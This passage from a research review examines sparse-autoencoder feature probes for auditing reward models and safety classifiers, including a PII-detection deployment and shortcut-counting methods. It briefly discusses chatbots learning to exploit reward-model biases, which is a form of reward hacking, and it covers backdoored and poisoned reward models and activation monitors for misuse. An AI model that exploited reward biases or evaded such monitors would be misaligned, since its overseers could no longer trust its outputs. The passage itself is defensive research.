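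GPT-4o-mini described one of the formatting features as sections highlighting key attributes of items or concepts, but all the feature's example texts contain the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Under Wu and colleagues' method, a judge who read this description could easily rate the feature relevant to helpfulness, and the classifier could go on rewarding bold text. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem because they chose features by how the features responded to formatting, not by their descriptions.

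*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model shifts training pressure towards the remaining biases. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for bold text might learn to write longer replies instead.

### Feature probes in production

Feature probes are also in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a classifier that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's safeguards for a language model.

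The developers couldn't train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so they trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, which is a large distribution shift. The feature probe found more of the personal data in real messages than the raw probes did, including raw probes that learn how much weight to give each token. The feature probe's F1 was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to do the task.

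This is one of the better results for feature probes, and it conflicts with Kantamneni and colleagues' findings. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including a larger shift in the data, many messages in Japanese, a smaller autoencoder, and a probe that classifies single tokens rather than whole texts. On English alone, the feature probe did no better than the raw probe. A small language model trained for the task matched the feature probe on one measure and beat it on another.

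The deployment provides little evidence about auditing. Goodfire describes the probe's features as very interpretable but gives no results to support this. The probe is also a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Unlike logistic regression, it has no single weight for each feature that shows the feature's influence.

Google's probes for Gemini use raw vectors. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, and they solved this by changing how the probe combines tokens, without using features. An audit could still be useful for such probes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, the training labels come from a language model judge. If the judge mistakes a harmless writing style for a sign of misuse, a probe can learn the same mistake, and a test on the judge's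 own labels won't detect the error.

### How many shortcuts an audit misses

A case report can show that a classifier's data contained a particular shortcut, such as academic formatting. If the report includes an intervention, it can also show that the classifier used the shortcut. But a list of the shortcuts an audit found doesn't show how many it missed.

An audit that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava searched the six parts of a preference benchmark for text patterns associated with the label. In one part, none of the 95 candidate patterns they tested had a significant association. They point out that this part may have no shortcut, or may have one that their rules can't express.

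Movva and colleagues partly measure what their features miss. Predictions from the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that reads the full text. The features therefore capture about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third could contain legitimate preferences, shortcuts or both. This measure also can't detect a shortcut whose feature has the wrong description.

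When researchers plant the faults themselves, they can count how many an audit misses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes tests on a poisoned reward model. Detectors that used autoencoder features did far better than those that used raw vectors. For two of the three kinds of fault, backdoors and injected text, correcting the 200 features flagged as abnormal also worked clearly better than correcting 200 random ones. For the third, in which paraphrasing a reply changes its score, correcting random features worked about as well. But planted faults may be easier to find than the ones a classifier picks up by accident.

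Two independent audits of a real classifier could give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts it uses. Suppose one team finds 12 shortcuts, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's shortcuts, so it probably found about half of all the shortcuts, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four have not been found. This assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to find. Both teams would tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total would probably be higher. If both used the same autoencoder, neither could find a shortcut that its features don't capture.
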